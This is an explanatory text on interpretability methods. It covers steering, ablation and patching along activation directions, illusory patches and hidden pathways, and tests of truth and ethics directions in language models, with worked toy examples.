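steering: h becomes h + a·d

ablation: h becomes h − (h·d)d

patching: h becomes h + (h′·d − h·d)d

Here a is the dose, and h′ is the activation the model computed for another text. Steering shifts every text's score by the same amount, ablation sets the score to zero, and patching replaces it with the other text's score. For example, if h = (3, 1), h′ = (−2, 4) and d = (1, 0), then steering with a = 2 gives (5, 1), ablation gives (0, 1) and patching gives (−2, 1).

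| Intervention | Expected result if the model uses d for the concept | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | The output changes as if the text had more of the concept | Sufficiency: changing d is enough to change the behaviour |
| Ablation | The model loses behaviour that depends on the concept | Necessity: the behaviour requires d |
| Patching | The output changes to suit the other text | Transmission: the difference between the texts reaches the output through d |

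Any large push can change a model's output, so researchers compare the direction with random directions of the same size. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) steered three models towards a direction for "unknown". On questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, the share of "I don't know" replies rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effects raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Most of the effect came from the chosen direction, but in the second model random directions produced an increase almost a third as large.

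Researchers should also try several doses of both signs. If the direction works as named, a larger dose should have a larger effect, at least until the text breaks down, and reversing the sign should reverse the effect. To measure side effects, Sadeghi and Becker compared the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated sentences before and after steering:

side effect = average over sentences of Σ p₀ log(p₀/p₁)

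where p₀ and p₁ are a token's probabilities without and with steering. They then compared directions at equal side effects, so that no direction could win just by disturbing the model more. Tests of other abilities, such as arithmetic, are still useful, because a push that barely affects unrelated sentences may disrupt a particular task.

When ablating d, setting the scores to their average is safer than setting them to zero. If the scores all lie between 9 and 11, setting them to zero creates an activation unlike any the model normally computes. Setting them to 10 removes the differences between texts without this problem.

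### A study where steering mostly worked

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, made directions for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models, using pairs of instructions such as "act happy" and "act sad". They steered each model both ways along each direction, and another language model judged which of the two replies better expressed the named state. Across the 32 combinations of model and state, the judge chose the expected reply 63% to 97% of the time, with a median of 82%. Every combination did better than chance.

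They also asked the models to rate their own states from 0 to 9. Steering moved the rating significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations. Going from the negative to the positive dose changed the rating by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state. In the two smallest Llama models, they also tested 20 random directions, and the named direction had a larger effect than all 20 in only four of eight cases.

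These results are good evidence that the directions affect behaviour related to their names, but it is less clear that each acts specifically on its own state. Without steering, a rating was more closely associated with its own state's direction than with any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations.

### Direction B can steer the answers too

In the running example, suppose the activation's component along A is t, which is +1 if the true answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". Its component along B is s, which records Maria's answer in the same way. A and B are at right angles, and the model answers "yes" whenever

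0.5t + 2s > 0

This model knows the truth but copies Maria, so it is right about 900 of the 1,000 questions.

A researcher who has named B "truth" finds that adding 2 to s makes every answer "yes" and subtracting 2 makes every answer "no". Steering along a random direction at right angles to both A and B has no effect. Patching B from a text where Maria says "yes" into one where she says "no" changes the answer to "yes". These results all fit the name "truth", even though it is the wrong name for B. Steering along A by the same amount changes no answers, because Maria's opinion outweighs it.

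Ablating B raises accuracy from 90% to 100%, because the model can no longer copy Maria. Removing a truth direction should not make a model more accurate, so this rise suggests that B may not track truth. But accuracy rises only if the model knows the answers. If it used only Maria's opinion, ablating B would leave it guessing and accuracy would fall to 50%, as expected from removing a truth direction.

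Questions that mention no person expose the mistake. In those texts s = 0, and the model relies on t:

| Intervention | Along A | Along B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with a = 2 | Every answer becomes "yes" | Every answer becomes "yes" |
| Ablation | Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% | Accuracy stays at 100% |
| Patching from a "yes" question into a "no" question | The answer becomes "yes" | The answer stays "no" |

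Steering along B still works because it has the same effect as inserting a person who says "yes". In a real model, steering might fail if the copying starts only when the text mentions somebody. Ablation and patching are more informative, because there is nothing along B to remove or transfer when the text mentions nobody. The researcher can count how many answers change without needing labels.

### A patch that works through a direction the model does not use

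The model does use B in this example. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching can also succeed along a direction that plays no part in the model's normal computation.

The problem can arise in two dimensions. Suppose a layer's activation is (x, y). The entry x is +1 if a text has the concept and −1 if it does not, but later layers ignore it. The entry y is zero in every text, but later layers would treat a positive value as a sign of the concept. The layer therefore normally contributes nothing, since x has no effect and y never varies. Now patch from a text with the concept, (1, 0), into a text without it, (−1, 0):

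| What the researcher patches | Patched activation | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Direction (1, 0) | (1, 0) | None |
| Direction (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | None |
| The whole layer | (1, 0) | None |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | Changes as if the text had the concept |

The two texts' scores on the diagonal direction differ by √2, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1). The difference in x determines the size of the patch, and the change in y produces the effect. A probe along the diagonal would also separate the two kinds of text perfectly, so the diagonal would pass both a reading test and a causal test although the model never uses it.

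Makelov and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish a sentence in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to somebody. The right ending is "Mary", because John is the giver. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it produces the desired output. They applied it to the activations inside one MLP, a part of the network that processes each token separately, and to the residual stream, the running total to which all parts of the network add their outputs. Earlier work had found that the MLP contributed little to the task.

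| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part later layers ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The figures are the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name, and a figure above 100% means the preference reversed on average. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They recommend searching the residual stream and not relying only on a direction's effect on the output to check its role.

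### The dispute over calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion" because they saw the effects it described as simply facts about how networks spread information across many units. They also thought the GPT-2 evidence was weak because patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 46.7% reduction matters even if few answers change, because several components usually contribute to one answer.

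In their reply to Makelov and colleagues, Wu and colleagues consider a toy network that turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third. The third entry carries the signal, so replacing its value at x = 1 with its value at x = 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues removed the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output and patched again, the output was only 1.8. They concluded that Makelov and colleagues' test would reject a direction that the network obviously uses.

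However, their calculation leaves the shortened direction with a length below one. Rescaled to length one, it is (0, 2, 1)/√5, which gives the patched activation (1, 1.6, 1.8) and restores the full effect, with an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The test still can't tell the two directions apart in this network, because the supposedly illusory one, (1, 1, 0)/√2, reduces to the same line and also gives 5. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes of the toy network makes the illusory direction take the role of the faithful one. Their argument about GPT-2 depends on treating parts such as MLPs as meaningful units.

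Both sides agree that the patch changes the output. That may be enough for someone who only wants to control the model, but naming a direction after what the model represents also requires knowing whether the model uses that direction when nobody intervenes.

### How often hidden pathways matter

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathways" for parts of a network that are inactive on ordinary inputs but affect behaviour under an intervention. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen found which interventions depended on the pathways by switching them off.

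One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". Most of the planted pathways drove single units outside their usual range. When these were present, they produced most of the effect in 81% to 100% of DAS's successful patches. On a task about matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, the share ranged from under 1% to 76%. A search that rewards only the final output will often use a hidden pathway when that is easier than using the model's own mechanism.

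Checking whether a patched activation looks ordinary gave misleading results on the pronoun task. On average, patches that worked through planted pathways were closer to ordinary activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen got better results by restricting later units to the range they take in normal runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the patch's effect disappeared. This distinguished the two kinds of success with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00, as long as the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their usual range.

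In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on unusual activity. The exception was a version of DAS that could not use the most prominent directions, where about 30% of successes on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious. The low rate elsewhere is encouraging, but the check detected at most 2.6% of successes that came through planted pathways keeping every unit within its normal range, so problems of that kind could be common and go unnoticed.

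### Redundancy can hide a real effect

Ablation can also fail to change the output when the model does use the direction. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes removing an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, from a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts. The effect of another attention layer then grew and partly made up for the loss. The model was trained without randomly switching off units, so such training cannot explain the compensation.

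For example, suppose one layer contributes 3 to the score of the right answer and a later layer contributes 1. If removing the earlier layer raises the later layer's contribution to 3, the total falls only from 4 to 3. A researcher who looks only at the final score would conclude that the removed layer contributed 1, when it contributed 3.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls a behaviour overdetermined when several pathways could each produce it alone. For example, a model might record truth along both the tested direction and another one, so that ablating either leaves its behaviour unchanged but ablating both makes the model fail. An ablation that has no effect therefore shows only that the model can produce the behaviour without that direction. The researcher can learn more by ablating several candidate directions together and by checking whether activations in later layers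 change to compensate.

### Flexible maps succeed even on random networks

Researchers sometimes test a whole proposed algorithm instead of a single direction. They use an alignment map to turn activations into the algorithm's variables, swap a variable's value between two texts, and convert the result back into an activation. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

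*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, for any algorithm and any network, some alignment map gives perfect accuracy. One condition is that different inputs always give different activations. An unrestricted map can then recover the input from the activation, carry out the algorithm itself, and return an activation that leads to the required output. In the paper's experiments, accuracy was nearly perfect even on networks with random weights. The maps also worked on held-out data, so testing on such data would not have revealed the problem.

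A single direction is a much more restricted map, and the paper suggests keeping the map linear when there is reason to think the model represents the concept linearly. A linear map can still succeed spuriously, as Makelov and colleagues showed with random MLP weights. Repeating the whole search on a randomised network, as with the null models described earlier, would show how much success the method can produce by itself.

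### The best direction for reading is not the best for steering

Schouten and Bloem's distinction between reading and changing a concept has now had a direct test. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions of the form

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

where Δ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, Σ describes how activations vary within a class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, w avoids variation that would interfere with reading the concept. When λ is very large, w points along Δ, the mean difference.

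The earlier example, where the activation is c·(1, 0) + z·(1, 1), shows the trade-off. Suppose the concept c is +1 or −1, and z is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| λ | Direction | Score | AUROC | Effect of adding the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | (1, −1) | c | 1 | c rises by 2, z falls by 1 |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 2c + z | 0.998 | c rises by 3, z falls by 1 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | c + z | 0.92 | c rises by 1, z stays the same |

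The mean difference, in the last row, reads c less accurately than the other two, but adding it changes nothing else.

Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best directions for reading had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But when their side effects were equal, the best reading direction for truthfulness shifted the models' preference towards true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference. Across ten layers in each model, the best steering directions were at least as close to the mean difference as the best reading directions in 59 of 60 cases.

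For sentiment, the best reading direction steered about as well as the mean difference. Directions between the two had 27% to 56% more effect than the mean difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same texts for reading and steering. The best direction between the two therefore seems to depend on the concept and the texts, and there is no particular reason to expect a search without labels to find it.

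A correctly named direction can also fail to steer the model at all. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) explains that a model may represent a concept in a form that does not align with its output, in which case adding the mean difference has little effect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a direction for answer correctness, none of which consistently improved the answers to new questions. One trained version raised its reward during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 new tasks. These tests were small, but they suggest that a failed intervention may reflect the method of intervention more than an error in the direction's name.

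### Comparing a direction with its rival

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) introduced the competing-target test, which checks whether steering acts on the named concept or on something it shares with similar concepts. Xu and Sun made one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarian ethics, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each vector was the difference between a model's activations when it was told to use that theory and when it was given a neutral instruction. Another language model then scored each reply from 0 to 1 for its use of each theory.

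Some invented scores show why the comparison matters:

| Steering | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Kantian vector | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.21, which looks like success if random vectors do nothing. But the utilitarian vector raises it by 0.19. The test therefore measures

specificity = target's score under its own vector − target's score under the rival's vector

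which is only 0.02 for either theory in this example.

In the three models that Xu and Sun tested, instructing the model to use one theory raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, with a combined difference of 0.75 to 1. Every vector in the main experiment had a specificity below 1/12, the smallest value they considered useful, and the shortfall was statistically significant in each case. At the lower dose, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical replies in a fifth to more than half of cases.

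The vectors were similar because both contained a general request to apply some ethical theory. Xu and Sun split them into a shared part s and a distinguishing part d, so that the Kantian vector was s + d and the utilitarian vector was s − d. The distinguishing part made up only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length. Steering along d alone, at greater strength, recovered 25% to 40% of the effect of the instructions, so the models seem to at least partly represent the difference between the two theories.

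Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone did pass the test in all three models, at a larger dose. The main limitation is that the scores came from language models. The two scoring models Xu and Sun used gave the same pass-or-fail result for each vector, but their Kantian scores agreed only weakly.

Campbell and Fiske's idea of discriminant evidence can be applied to an intervention. Someone who steers with a "deception" direction could build a role-play direction in the same way and score the replies for both deception and role-play. Deception probes made from pairs of instructions seem likely to share the weakness of the ethics vectors.

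### Whether the direction tracks the concept or the likely answer

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that directions named after correctness, safety or bias mainly track which answer has more probability mass, rather than those concepts. An answer's mass is the total probability of all the ways the model could express it, which the paper calls the answer's "basin". For example, "42" and "The answer is 42" belong to the same basin.

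In one experiment, probes were trained with correct labels to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. One group was trained on questions where the model favoured the right answer, and the other on questions where it favoured a wrong one. On new questions, the first group chose the right answer more often than a baseline that picked the answer text with the highest average log probability per token. The second group did worse than the baseline in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

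Probes trained only on wrong answers also worked. For each training question, Yu and colleagues used two wrong answers and trained the probe to pick the more probable one. On a set of science questions, such a probe for Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline. This is hard to explain if the probe needs to learn what makes an answer correct.

They then steered Gemma-3-4B with a fixed vector, the average difference between correct and wrong answers. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, whether correct or wrong. If steering doubled the log odds of the preferred answer, for instance, a correct answer with a probability of 0.7 would rise to 0.84, but one with a probability of 0.3 would fall to 0.16. On a test where the model already got most questions right, the vector would look like a truth direction.

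The experiments don't show that models lack a separate truth direction. Yu and colleagues built the steering vector only from questions where the correct answer was also the more probable one, so its construction didn't separate truth from probability. The redesigned probe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* did separate them, ranking true answers above false ones even when the false ones were much more probable. The effect was also smaller when a model reasoned through mathematics problems before answering. Probes trained on questions where a wrong answer was more common still chose a correct solution 71% of the time, compared with 79% for probes trained on the other questions.

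The results are still strong evidence that a correctness direction can track the model's preferred answer when that answer is also the correct one in the examples used to build the direction. A simple test of a supposed truth direction is therefore to steer towards truth on questions the model usually gets wrong. If the direction tracks truth, the correct answer should become more likely there too.
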